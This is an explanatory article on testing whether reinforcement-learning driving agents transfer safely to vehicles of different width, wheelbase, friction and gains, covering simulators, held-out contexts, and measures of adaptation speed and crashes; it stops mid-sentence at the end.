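# Testing whether reinforcement learning drivers transfer safely when the vehicle changes

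## Driving agents, simulators and changes in the vehicle

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical scores for the results. Researchers use it to train driving agents, mostly in simulators, where repeated crashes injure no one. A simulated car has a particular width, mass, steering response and tyre grip. The agent may later control a vehicle that differs in any of these, such as a delivery van instead of a hatchback, or the same hatchback with worn tyres and four passengers. An agent that drove well in the first vehicle may drive badly in the second. Experimenters can measure how much worse it drives by changing the simulated vehicle and keeping everything else the same.

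### A right turn as a learning problem

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) trains a small simulated car to turn right around a corner and reach a fixed goal. The *state* is the information the agent has at one moment, here the car's x and y coordinates, velocity and steering angle. The *action* is the next command, a steering angle and a velocity. After each step the simulator returns a *reward*, which in this task is minus the distance to the goal (the sum of the distances along the x and y axes), plus a bonus of 100 for arriving. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the car reaches the goal or when something else stops the run first. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and training adjusts this rule to maximize the total reward in an episode.

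Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ onwards is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long overview of the field, illustrates discounting with a single reward of 1 at the end of an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that gets there in 15 steps scores 0.86 and one that needs 17 steps scores 0.84, so faster agents score higher. In the right turn, the distance penalty has the same effect even without discounting, because it applies at every step before the car reaches the goal. A quick line runs close to the inside of the corner, where a small error puts the car off the road.

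*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) divides methods for finding a good policy into two families, according to whether the agent models its environment. Model-free methods learn the policy directly from experience. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a physical car this way. The reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control, and the policy improved over a few episodes without any explicit model of how the car moves.

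Model-based methods learn a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and the agent can then plan with it. Zhang and colleagues built on a planner called PETS, which Chua and colleagues had published in 2018. It trains several neural networks on recorded driving, and each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state. The planner takes a candidate sequence of actions $A$ and rolls it forward through the networks many times, sampling a next state at every step, so that one sequence yields $N$ imagined drives with rewards $r^1, \dots, r^N$. The score of the sequence is the average:

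$$R(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^i$$

An evolutionary search refines the candidate action sequences. The car carries out only the first action of the best sequence, and the calculation then repeats from the car's new state. The networks tend to disagree where they have had little data, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove.

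The choice between a planning agent and a model-free policy matters once the vehicle changes. A planning agent keeps its knowledge of how the old vehicle moves in a dynamics model, and recorded drives in the new vehicle can start to correct that model without changing the goal or the reward. A model-free policy has no separate part to correct, because it stores what it learned about the car in the same weights as what it learned about corners. *Reinforcement Learning* also notes that model-free methods can need a great many interactions to find a good policy.

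### The vehicle as a context

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and a transition function $T(s, a)$ that gives the probabilities of the next state. This describes one fixed environment, so it is a poor fit for a fleet of different cars. According to *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), policies trained with deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) also tend to overfit to the parameters of that environment.

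In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) extended the Markov decision process with websites in mind rather than cars. A visitor's age or location affects how they click and stays the same for the whole visit, but the website often has no record of it. Hallak and colleagues called such a hidden, static quantity the *context*, $c$. A contextual Markov decision process assigns each context its own decision process, and all these processes share the same states and actions. Later authors also use the term when the agent can observe the context.

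For driving, $c$ can be a list of physical parameters such as width, mass, steering response and grip. The transition function becomes $T(s, a, c)$, so a car entering a bend at a given speed and steering angle follows the bend if $c$ specifies the grip of dry asphalt, but runs straight on towards the outside if $c$ specifies the grip of ice. The parameters stay fixed within an episode and may change between episodes.

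*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026), whose agents race simulated cars, defines one set of contexts for training and holds out a separate set that doesn't overlap with it. Contexts inside the set that training sampled from are *in-distribution*, and those outside it are *out-of-distribution*. A context can be out-of-distribution even if each of its values appeared in training. In an example from *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or varies gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is out-of-distribution because training never combined those two values. Similarly, an agent trained on wide cars and on heavy cars may be unprepared for a car that is both wide and heavy.

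A context can also include factors unrelated to the vehicle, which the survey sorts by the part of the decision process they change. Weather and lighting change what the agent observes. A new location changes the agent's starting states, a new destination changes the reward, and a different road surface changes the transition function. *Physical domain shift* is a change between training and test in a physical property of the vehicle or the road, such as mass, width or grip. It is worth separating from the other kinds of change because success with one is weak evidence of success with the other.

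Two recent experiments tested transfer to new maps and traffic. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, where policies that had adapted to the new city clearly beat those that had not. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) moved agents between two collections of traffic scenes, which averaged 85 and 52 vehicles per scene, and performance generally fell. Both experiments changed the car's surroundings, so it remains unknown how the same agents would drive a car with a longer braking distance.

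In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (2026), policies trained in one simulator drove a racetrack in a more detailed one without further training. Every policy finished on the dry track. The experimenters then added patches of ice, keeping the map and car the same, and defined failure as a loss of stability that ended in a spin. The best policy, whose training had included ice, covered 83.4% of the track. Policies trained with ice consistently got farther than those trained without it.

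Tests of this sort used to be rare. Of the 55 test environments in the survey, 42 vary the states, 29 vary what the agent observes and 19 vary the dynamics, but only one varies the dynamics alone. According to the survey, this is because recolouring or rearranging a scene is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters.

### Why width is a special case

Most physical parameters act through the transition function, which determines how states follow one another. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a benchmark library with 145 adjustable context features, mostly physical ones such as friction, gravity and mass. By their count, 99% of the features affect the transition function and only 4% affect the reward. For example, a heavier car takes longer to stop, but the position of its centre relative to the kerb still means the same thing.

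Zhang and colleagues defined a *catastrophe*, an event that the experimenter rules unacceptable, as the car touching the boundary of the road. A wide car touches the boundary at positions where a narrow car does not, so the hidden variable that represents the environment in their set-up determines both how the car moves and which states are unsafe.

Simple geometry shows the size of the effect. A car of width $w$ in the centre of a lane of width $L$ has on each side a clearance of

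$$\frac{L - w}{2}$$

*TerraTransfer* (2026) trains simulated passenger cars with realistic widths of 1.5 to 2.5 m. If the lane is 3.5 m wide, the narrowest car has (3.5 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.0 m of clearance on each side when centred, and the widest has (3.5 − 2.5) / 2 = 0.5 m. If a centred car drifts sideways, the clearance on the side it drifts toward shrinks by the distance it drifts.

| Distance of the car's centre from the lane's centre | Clearance, 1.5 m car | Clearance, 2.5 m car |
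|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.7 m | 0.3 m | −0.2 m (over the line) |

The most important row is the last, where both cars follow the same path, 0.7 m off centre. This path is comfortable for the narrow car but a failure for the wider one, as is every path that strays between 0.5 and 1.0 m from the centre. An agent trained only in the narrow car was never penalised for using that strip of road, so its training gave it no reason to avoid it.

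The margin shrinks when the car is not parallel to the lane. A rectangle of length $l$ and width $w$ at an angle $\theta$ to the lane reaches $(w\cos\theta + l\sin\theta)/2$ to each side of its centre. At 5 degrees, a car 4.5 m long loses about 0.19 m of clearance at either width, which is a fifth of the narrow car's margin and nearly two fifths of the wide car's. The wide car has the least room for error in corners, where it has to turn and the reward favours the inside line.

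A car's width may also affect how it moves. Zhang and colleagues plotted the true paths of cars of several widths under the same sequence of commands. They describe a spread of paths, which suggests that the wider cars in this simulator did not move exactly like the narrow ones. If so, an experiment that changes a car's width also changes its motion, and either change could cause a collision.

An agent can detect differences in mass and grip from the car's motion, for example when the car brakes late or slides. If width changed only which positions count as collisions, a wide car and a narrow car would respond identically to every command until one of them touched something, so the agent could not work out which car it had by driving on open road. A simulator in which width also affects the motion gives the agent a clue that it might not otherwise get. However, an engineer can measure a car's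 width and give it to the agent, which nobody can do for the grip of the next patch of road. *TerraTransfer* takes this approach and includes the vehicle's dimensions in the agent's observations.

Supplying the context, or at least an estimate of it, has a theoretical justification. Benjamins and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in every context is guaranteed to exist only if the policy can depend on the context. Their proof uses what they call a conflict state, which occurs in two contexts and calls for a different action in each. The approach to a tight corner could be a conflict state, because from the same position and at the same speed, the best move may be to cut in with a narrow car and to swing wide with a broad one. A policy without information about width must act the same way in both cars, so it can either drive cautiously and lose time in the narrow car or drive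 fast and hit the kerb in the wide one. If there is no conflict state, one policy can serve both cars. Whether there is a conflict state depends on how different the cars are and how much room the road leaves.

### What a test can ask

A test on a changed vehicle can measure *zero-shot transfer*, which is performance in a new context with no further training of the agent's weights. The agent's behaviour may still change during the drive. The policies of Grooten and colleagues receive no description of the car at test time, so part of the network infers the context from a short record of recent observations and actions. This still counts as zero-shot because the weights stay fixed, although it is adaptation in the everyday sense.

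*Adaptation* means improvement from data that the agent gathers in the new environment, and the obvious measure of its speed is how much data it takes. *CAR* (2026), a method for predicting the motion of an unfamiliar vehicle, uses three recorded trajectories from that vehicle to find and weight the most similar vehicles in its existing data, and to regulate its updates. Its mean squared prediction error was 0.734, against 0.929 for a rival model whose weights were fine-tuned on 400 trajectories. The spread around both figures is about as large as the figures themselves, so the saving in data is more impressive than the gain in accuracy. The test scored only predictions, so it doesn't show how often a car using either model would hit a kerb.

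Hallak and colleagues point out that when the context is hidden, some loss is guaranteed in each new episode until the learner has identified the context. For a website that loss is a badly chosen advertisement, but for a car it may be a collision. An agent that learns to drive the new vehicle perfectly after nine crashes gets the same final score as one that does so without crashing. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues, who trained agents on narrow simulated cars and tested them on cars up to twice as wide as the widest training car, judged them on catastrophes as well as on reward and speed.

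Crashes are hard to avoid in training because the agent has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. In a common method, the agent usually takes the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability $\epsilon$ it takes a random one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and ten decisions per second, it issues about one random command per second. In a simulator, the worst result is a crash that requires a reset and provides useful data about where the limits are, but on a road the same command can injure someone. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls exploration without damage a crucial challenge for learning in the real world. The remedies it lists, such as a safety driver or a device that takes over when the car leaves the road, rely on something other than the learning agent to prevent the accident.

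Zhang and colleagues built this difference into their experiment. A car that touches the boundary generally carries on in the *source* environments, where the agent trains, but the same touch ends the episode in the *target* environment, where the agent must cope with the new car. Kendall and colleagues did let a real car learn as it drove, with a person ready to take the wheel. The survey on zero-shot generalisation regards that as the exception, because current algorithms often aren't safe or data-efficient enough to learn during deployment, and even an agent that will keep learning after deployment has to drive reasonably well from the start.

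## How simulators vary the vehicle between training and test

To change the vehicle in a simulator, an experimenter chooses which physical parameters to vary and finds where they act in the simulator's equations. The experimenter then sets the range of values for training, reserves other values for the test, and decides what the agent may observe about its own car. Two experiments can both be described as testing an agent on unseen cars but differ so much in these choices that their scores can't be compared.

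### Where the parameters act

Benjamins and colleagues let the experimenter choose the parameters, as long as the changed environment still makes physical sense and the task remains possible. If gravity were reversed, for example, their simulated robots would fly upwards and never reach the goal. A car wider than the road would similarly make a driving task impossible.

Fast driving simulators often move the car with a *kinematic bicycle model*. This model merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that neither slides sideways. Let $x$ and $y$ be the position of the centre of the rear axle, $\theta$ the car's heading, $v$ its speed and $b$ its wheelbase, the distance between the axles. The agent commands a steering angle $u_\delta$ and an acceleration $u_a$. The car then responds with

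$$\delta = k_\delta u_\delta, \qquad a = k_a u_a$$

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{b}, \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

A dot marks a rate of change. The simulator multiplies each rate by a short time step, such as 0.1 s, and adds the result to the current state. The steering gain $k_\delta$ and the acceleration gain $k_a$ set how strongly the car responds to commands. With a steering gain of 0.9, for example, a command of 10 degrees turns the front wheel by 9 degrees. The wheelbase $b$ appears only in the equation for the heading, where a larger value makes the car turn more slowly.

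In *TerraTransfer*, the agent commands jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and the simulator derives acceleration, speed, steering and position from it.

These equations do not include mass, so an experimenter has to imitate a heavier car, for instance by lowering the acceleration gain. This reproduces the slower response, but not the way a heavy load presses some tyres harder onto the road than others.

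### One turn with two wheelbases

At a fixed steering angle, the centre of the rear axle follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{b}{\tan\delta}$$

Suppose two cars, with wheelbases of 2.5 m and 3.5 m, start from the same point with the same heading. Both keep their front wheels steered at 10 degrees and drive 22.3 m, which turns the shorter car by 90 degrees.

| | Wheelbase 2.5 m | Wheelbase 3.5 m |
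|---|---|---|
| Turning radius at 10 degrees | 14.2 m | 19.8 m |
| Change of heading after 22.3 m | 90° | 64° |
| Distance moved forwards | 14.2 m | 17.9 m |
| Distance moved sideways | 14.2 m | 11.2 m |
| Steering angle needed for a 14.2 m radius | 10.0° | 13.9° |

The longer car finishes 3.9 m outside the shorter car's path, more than the width of a 3.5 m lane. An agent that had learned this corner as a fixed sequence of commands would end up in the next lane or off the road. If the agent instead corrected its steering during the turn, it would detect that the car was turning too slowly and add the missing 3.9 degrees.

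The table also shows that two changes can nearly cancel each other. If the longer car has a steering gain of 1.4, a command of 10 degrees produces a radius of 14.0 m, almost the same as the shorter car's radius with a gain of 1. This vehicle differs from the original by 40% in two parameters, but the agent would encounter little difference in this turn.

### The friction limit and the footprint

The bicycle model lets a car take any bend at any speed. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found that this caused trouble. They trained policies by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars, and in early experiments the cars took sharp curves at speeds that would be impossible on a real road. They therefore limited the total acceleration to what the tyres can supply:

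$$\sqrt{a^2 + \left(\frac{v^2}{R}\right)^2} \le \mu g$$

Here $v^2/R$ is the sideways acceleration in a turn, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, which they drew from the range 0.7 to 1.3 for each vehicle. If the agent's commands exceed this limit, the car runs wide. In the 14.2 m turn, a car that is neither braking nor accelerating reaches the limit at $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, which is 9.9 m/s for the lowest friction and 13.4 m/s for the highest. At 12 m/s, the car with the most grip can follow the turn, but the tightest turn the car with the least grip can make has a radius of 21 m. Braking uses some of the same grip, so a car with $\mu = 0.7$ that brakes at 4 m/s² has 5.6 of its 6.9 m/s² left for cornering.

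Below 9.9 m/s, every value of $\mu$ in this range produces the same turn. The reward in the same experiment penalises sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², which this turn reaches at 6.5 m/s. An agent that strictly obeyed the penalty would drive identically on the best and worst tyres, so it would get a perfect score on a test of robustness to friction without the change in friction ever affecting it.

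These equations describe the motion of a single point. To detect collisions, the simulator places a rectangle with the car's length and width around that point and checks whether it overlaps the road edge or another vehicle. This rectangle is the *footprint*, and in a turn it sweeps a strip of road wider than the car. For example, a car 1.8 m wide with a 2.5 m wheelbase and a body extending 0.9 m beyond the front axle sweeps a strip 2.18 m wide when it follows the 14.2 m radius. With a 3.5 m wheelbase, the strip is 2.43 m wide. The agent therefore needs 25 cm more road with the longer wheelbase, even after it has learned the new steering.

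Sisask and colleagues inspected 56 failures of their policies in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car was near the edge and steered away so sharply that its rear end swung into the edge. These collisions happened even though the policies received the car's length and width as inputs.

### Choosing which vehicles to hold out

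The simplest test extends one parameter beyond its training range, as Zhang and colleagues did when they trained on narrow cars and tested on wider ones. Moving the test value further from the training range in steps shows where performance starts to fall, and because only one parameter changes, it is the likely cause of any failure. However, the size of the change in the parameter may not match how much the driving task changes.

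Benjamins and colleagues show this on the task of swinging a pendulum upright, which deep reinforcement learning solved years ago. They trained an agent on the standard pendulum and then multiplied one parameter at a time by factors from 0.1 to 2.2. Changing the maximum starting angle or starting speed made almost no difference, but changing gravity or the pendulum's length made the agent perform much worse. Multiplying the cap on the pendulum's speed by any factor below 0.7 made the task hard, but the difficulty dropped abruptly above that point, so an experimenter who tested only factors of 0.8 and above would have called the agent robust.

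Some evidence suggests that changes in friction affect a driving task more smoothly. *CARoL* (2025) adapts to a new task by weighting policies from earlier ones. It learned how similar a new car-racing task was to three old ones, and the weight it gave an old task generally fell as the difference in friction grew. This is a useful check on a held-out range because it measures the difference the method detects, so testers don't have to assume that the parameter's units reflect it.

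A large change can also mislead in the other direction, by making the task impossible for anyone. For this, Benjamins and colleagues propose the *optimality gap*, the average difference between the best achievable return in a context and the return of the policy under test:

$$\mathcal{OG} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[G_{c,\pi^*} - G_{c,\pi}\right]$$

Since the best return is usually unknown, researchers train a separate specialist in each context and use its score instead. When balancing a pole on a cart, with 64 different pole lengths, one general agent trained on all 64 still finished around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists. Training a specialist for every test car takes a lot of computation, and a specialist can itself fall short of the best possible driving. But if a specialist for the wide car hits the kerb as often as the transferred agent does, the collisions are due to the road rather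 than the change of car.

Varying two parameters together on a grid can reveal failures that neither causes alone. Grooten and colleagues varied a racing car's engine power and mass, training between 75% and 125% of the standard values and testing between 50% and 150%. On their 21-by-21 grid, 121 settings lie inside the training range and 320 outside it. The settings outside differ greatly in difficulty. With half the power and half the mass, the car keeps its usual power-to-mass ratio, so it should accelerate much as before. With 150% of the power and half the mass, the ratio triples, and one of the tested methods struggled most with light, powerful cars. An agent with no information about the car still completed laps in 98.75% of the unseen settings, so most of this grid was a weak test of whether an agent can finish a lap.

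Benjamins and colleagues found a similar effect in the cart-pole task. An agent without access to the values of gravity and pole length did much better when these two varied together than with the other combinations they tried. They suspect that the two effects cancelled out. Averaging over a grid hides such patterns, so a map of the individual results is more useful.

Which parameter combinations an agent trains on matters as much as how many. Benjamins and colleagues compared training on combinations from across the full ranges of two parameters with training in which each parameter varied only a little, or only one varied at a time. The narrower training sets leave out combinations such as the wide and heavy car described earlier, where the agent has seen each value but never both together. No agent in their experiment handled such combinations reliably, whether or not it could observe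 the parameters.

The features of real cars vary together. A van, for example, is taller, longer and heavier than a hatchback. Grooten and colleagues therefore also took about 500 cars from the catalogue of a racing game, scored each by how unusual its combination of features was, and held out the most unusual fifth for testing. Their method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits the catalogue at random and counts a car as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. This makes every test vehicle a plausible car rather than a calculated mix of features. However, the score depends on the catalogue and on the list of features, which includes the type of power source as well as mass and width, so a car can be an outlier for reasons that hardly affect how it corners. When such a car crashes, it is also hard to tell which of its unusual features was responsible.

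The fourth kind of test came about by accident, because the game's developers adjust its physics from time to time. Grooten and colleagues took policies trained only on the old version and ran them in the updated one. They did not know exactly what had changed, so they could not have tuned their agents to it or included it in the description of the car. This makes the test the closest of the four to real deployment, where nobody may have thought to list the differences that matter. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the update may have been large or small and may have made some cars easier to drive. A good result shows that the agent handled this update but gives little basis for predicting how it would handle the next one.

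### What the agent may observe

A parameter is *visible* if the agent receives its value as an input and *hidden* otherwise. Sisask and colleagues give the policy its car's length and width but hide the friction and both gains. Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that they modelled their work on, also varies cars' steering and acceleration capabilities but includes these in the agent's observations. *TerraTransfer* gives the agent the car's dimensions and four response coefficients. All three train on varied vehicles, but the agents that receive their gains as inputs have a simpler problem.

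Revealing the car's width to the agent helps it at a narrow gap. Suppose that widths are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 m and that two parked lorries leave a gap of 2.2 m. An agent that knows its width can drive through in the 70% of cars that fit and wait in the others, with no collisions. If width is hidden and the car's motion gives no clue to it, an agent that always drives through collides in 30% of episodes, and one that always waits holds back the 70% of cars that would have fitted.

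Whether a test should reveal a property to the driving policy depends on whether the operator will know it. An engineer can measure the car's width but not the grip of the road ahead, so a realistic test reveals the width and hides the grip. Steering response falls in between because an engineer can measure it on a new car, but it may change with wear.

Giving the agent the simulator's parameters doesn't always help. Benjamins and colleagues appended the values to the agent's observations. On a simulated walker moving through a medium of changing thickness, this made learning faster and more stable and reduced failures in the test. On the pendulum with changing length, it made no meaningful difference on average, and for some lengths the agent without the information performed far better.

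In racing experiments by Grooten and colleagues, the agent that received the true description of the car was the fastest on all three tracks in cars from the training set. In unseen cars, it finished laps in a smaller share of vehicles than any other agent on two of the three tracks. A plausible reason is that a network has no basis for handling input values that were absent from training, so an accurate description of an unfamiliar car can make it behave strangely. Giving the agent the car's width makes the task easier in principle, but it helps with unseen widths only if the agent has learned a rule that holds beyond the widths it trained on.

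An agent's observations can also reveal vehicle parameters that a test is meant to hide. In the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, a standard small driving task, the agent receives an image of the track from above, with indicators for speed, steering and rotation at the bottom. If the image includes the car, it shows the car's size.

### What open simulators allow

The simulator determines which of these tests are possible. *The CARL Environment*, AutoML's documentation for the Benjamins et al. benchmark, shows how to set each context feature by name. (The benchmark is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' method, which is also abbreviated CARL.) The benchmark's vehicle racing task is more limited, since the experimenter can choose only which vehicle the agent drives, and the agent sees only images. An experimenter can hold out whole vehicles for testing but can't widen one car by 10% while keeping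 its other properties fixed.

| Simulator | How the car moves | What an experimenter can change |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamins et al. vehicle racing | Two-dimensional physics engine | The vehicle, from a fixed list |
| gym-duckietown | Small robot driven by two wheels | Motor gain and balance, wheel spacing |
| highway-env | Kinematic bicycle model | Length and width, by editing the code |
| MetaDrive | Three-dimensional physics engine | Size class, wheel friction, engine and brake force, steering limit |
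| CARLA | Three-dimensional game engine | The vehicle, and its mass, centre of mass, drag, tyre friction and steering limit |
| Assetto Corsa Gym | Commercial racing game | The car, from those available in the game |

Some of these simulators need work before they can run a vehicle test. Zhang and colleagues used a modified copy of gym-duckietown to simulate cars of different widths. In their code repository, *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*, they also warn that the simulator needs a real or virtual display and that they had limited success running it on servers without one.

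CARLA offers the widest choice of ready-made road vehicles in the table, and its *Vehicle catalogue* includes cars, vans, trucks, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. GRAIC's *Vehicles*, which describes a racing competition based on CARLA, lists both the tiny BMW Isetta and the Tesla Cybertruck. Swapping one for the other changes nearly everything about the vehicle at once, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the outlier test. Adjusting one physical setting of a single car gives a cleaner experiment than swapping cars.

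More detailed simulators run more slowly. Sisask and colleagues consider CARLA's throughput too low for large-scale reinforcement learning. *TerraTransfer* represents the world as boxes and lines, and reached about 3 million agent steps per second on 16 graphics processors. At 0.1 s per step, this is more than 80 hours of driving every second, enough to cover many combinations of vehicle and situation. However, these combinations can include only the parameters in the simulator's equations, so a purely kinematic simulator cannot show what happens when a heavy load makes the tyres slide, however much driving it simulates.

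A more detailed vehicle model is worth using when the question requires it. *CarEnv*, a light two-dimensional simulator, uses a kinematic model for parking, where speeds are low and tyres barely slip, and a dynamic model with tyre forces for racing on winding roads. Gym-Khana offers several models of vehicle motion, including a multi-body model and one for drifting. An experimenter could train a driver with one model and test it with another, turning the accidental physics update into a repeatable test.

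Sisask and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive, a fast simulator, and tested them in CARLA. In PufferDrive the policy's steering and acceleration act on the car directly, whereas in CARLA they pass through more complex dynamics. Policies trained with fixed steering and acceleration gains steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress. Varying both gains by 10% either way during training was crucial to getting the cars to drive in CARLA, although neither gain corresponds to a specific feature of CARLA's physics.

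## How adaptation speed and catastrophic failures are measured

An adaptation experiment produces a record of episodes in the new vehicle, each with a score and possibly a crash. Experimenters can summarise that record in many ways, and their choice may change which agent ranks higher. The invented record below comes from two agents practising a 20 m right turn in a car wider than any they trained on. A completed turn earns up to 100 points, and faster turns earn more. A car that never moves earns 0, and a crash (marked ×) ends the episode with a few points for progress. Both agents update their weights after each episode.

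| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 10 × | 15 × | 80 | 20 × | 90 | 20 × | 90 | 95 | 25 × | 95 |
| Careful agent | 30 | 10 × | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 75 |

### Measures of learning speed

Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, list five measures of how much an agent gains from earlier training, compared with an agent that learns the new task from scratch. Let $S_i$ be the score in episode $i$ and $N$ the number of episodes. The *jumpstart* is the advantage before any learning in the target environment:

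$$J = S_1 - S_1^{\text{scratch}}$$

If the agent that starts from scratch scores 0 in its first episode, the jumpstart is 10 points for the fast agent and 30 for the careful one. $S_1$ on its own is the zero-shot score. Neither score measures how the agent learns afterwards.

The *time to threshold* is the number of episodes an agent needs to reach a chosen score $\tau$:

$$T_\tau = \min\{\, i : S_i \ge \tau \,\}$$

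With a threshold of 60, the fast agent needs 3 episodes to reach it and the careful agent needs 7. Taylor and Stone object that the threshold may be arbitrary, and with a threshold of 80 the careful agent never reaches it. The count also depends on what qualifies as reaching the threshold, because the fast agent crashes in three of the seven episodes after it first reaches 60. If an agent has to stay at 60 or above until the end of the test, the fast agent needs 10 episodes and the careful agent still needs 7.

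The *total reward* is the sum of the scores, or the area under the learning curve:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i$$

The fast agent has the higher total score, 540 to 500, but the result depends on when the test stops. If the careful agent kept scoring 75, as in its last episode, and the fast agent kept averaging 71.7, as in its last three, their totals would be equal after 12 more episodes.

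Dividing the gain in total reward by the total of the agent that starts from scratch gives the *transfer ratio*:

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{total}} - S_{\text{total}}^{\text{scratch}}}{S_{\text{total}}^{\text{scratch}}}$$

If learning from scratch yields 200 points, the ratios are 1.7 and 1.5. Taylor and Stone warn that adding a constant to every score changes the ratio. An extra 100 points per episode would lower the two ratios to 0.28 and 0.25 without changing the driving. Rewards that consist mostly of penalties, as in Zhang and colleagues' right-turn task, are worse because they can make the ratio negative even when transfer helps. If the agent trained from scratch totals −200 and the transferred agent −100, the ratio is −0.5.

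*Asymptotic performance* is the level at which learning flattens out. Ten episodes are rarely enough to tell whether it has, so the average of the last few is a practical substitute. Over the last three episodes, the agents' averages are almost equal, at 71.7 and 70.0. On the last episode alone, the fast agent leads 95 to 75.

An experimenter must also decide whether to count the earlier training as part of the learning time. Taylor and Stone consider both choices reasonable. For a driving agent, it makes sense to report simulated and real episodes separately, because simulated ones use computing time while real ones may cause a collision. Zhang and colleagues gave one version of a rival method 20 times as many simulated training episodes as their own method. This puts their method at a disadvantage if only the target episodes count, and makes the rival appear to need less training than it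 did if the extra episodes aren't reported.

### The best score so far

Zhang and colleagues measure reward by a running maximum, the best score the agent has achieved up to episode $t$:

$$M_t = \max(S_1, \dots, S_t)$$

They average this over ten random seeds. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so different seeds give different starting weights and chance events. The running maximum can never fall, because a bad episode leaves the earlier best score in place. The fast agent's running maximum is 10, 15, 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, which hides all three crashes after episode 3.

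The running maximum also rises when an agent learns nothing. Suppose an agent completes the turn by luck in 20% of episodes and never improves. The chance that it has completed at least one turn is 20% after one episode and $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, after ten. Averaged over many seeds, the running maximum looks like a smooth learning curve.

A caption in the paper's appendix describes a milder version, in which the experimenters test the agent at six points, average five test drives at each, and take the running maximum of these averages. If the agent's success rate stayed constant at 20%, the expected running maximum would still rise from 20% to 44%.

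Racing researchers often report a best lap time, which is a running minimum with the same weakness. Remonda, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing*, pretrained one agent on data from a simple vehicle model and another on data from a detailed racing simulator. After both adapted to a new track in the detailed simulator, their best laps were 115.90 s and 114.16 s respectively, a difference of 1.5%. But the agent pretrained on the simpler data took 36 episodes to achieve its first success and failed 46 times, while the other took 8 episodes and failed 18 times.

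The choice between a best score and a final score can change which method appears better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a set of 26 Atari games. The method CURL had appeared to beat another method, DER, but CURL's published score was its maximum during training and DER's was not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it came out far ahead.

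A running maximum is useful if the operator can save and use the weights from the best episode. That episode may have been lucky, so new test drives with the saved weights give a fairer score than the episode itself.

### Measures of failure

Let $k_i$ be the number of crashes in episode $i$ and $d_i$ the distance driven. Three common measures are the total number of crashes, the number per episode and the distance per crash:

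$$K = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k_i, \qquad \frac{K}{N}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i}{K}$$

The fast agent crashes five times and the careful agent once. If crashes happen halfway round the turn on average, the fast agent drives 5 × 20 + 5 × 10 = 150 m, or 30 m per crash. The careful agent drives 190 m with one crash, but 190 m per crash is a very rough estimate because it is based on a single crash.

Distance per crash allows comparisons between tests of different lengths, but it also depends on the route. A car has fewer chances to clip a corner on a kilometre of straight road than on a kilometre of tight bends. If a test has no crashes, distance per crash is undefined, and the test shows only that no crash occurred over the distance driven.

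A separate count of crashes in the first few episodes shows the risk before the agent has had time to learn. The fast agent crashes twice in its first three episodes and the careful agent once. The careful agent's overall rate of one crash in ten episodes probably understates its risk at the start and overstates it at the end. The early count matters most to an operator who would withdraw a car after one collision.

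Some tests assign a cost to each unsafe step instead of counting crashes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses a cluttered space and incurs a cost when it runs into something. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper on these tasks, expected researchers to train more agents directly in the real world, where costs during learning matter as much as the final policy. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) uses two measures from their work. If $c_{i,t}$ is the cost at step $t$ of episode $i$, and training takes $T$ steps in all, then

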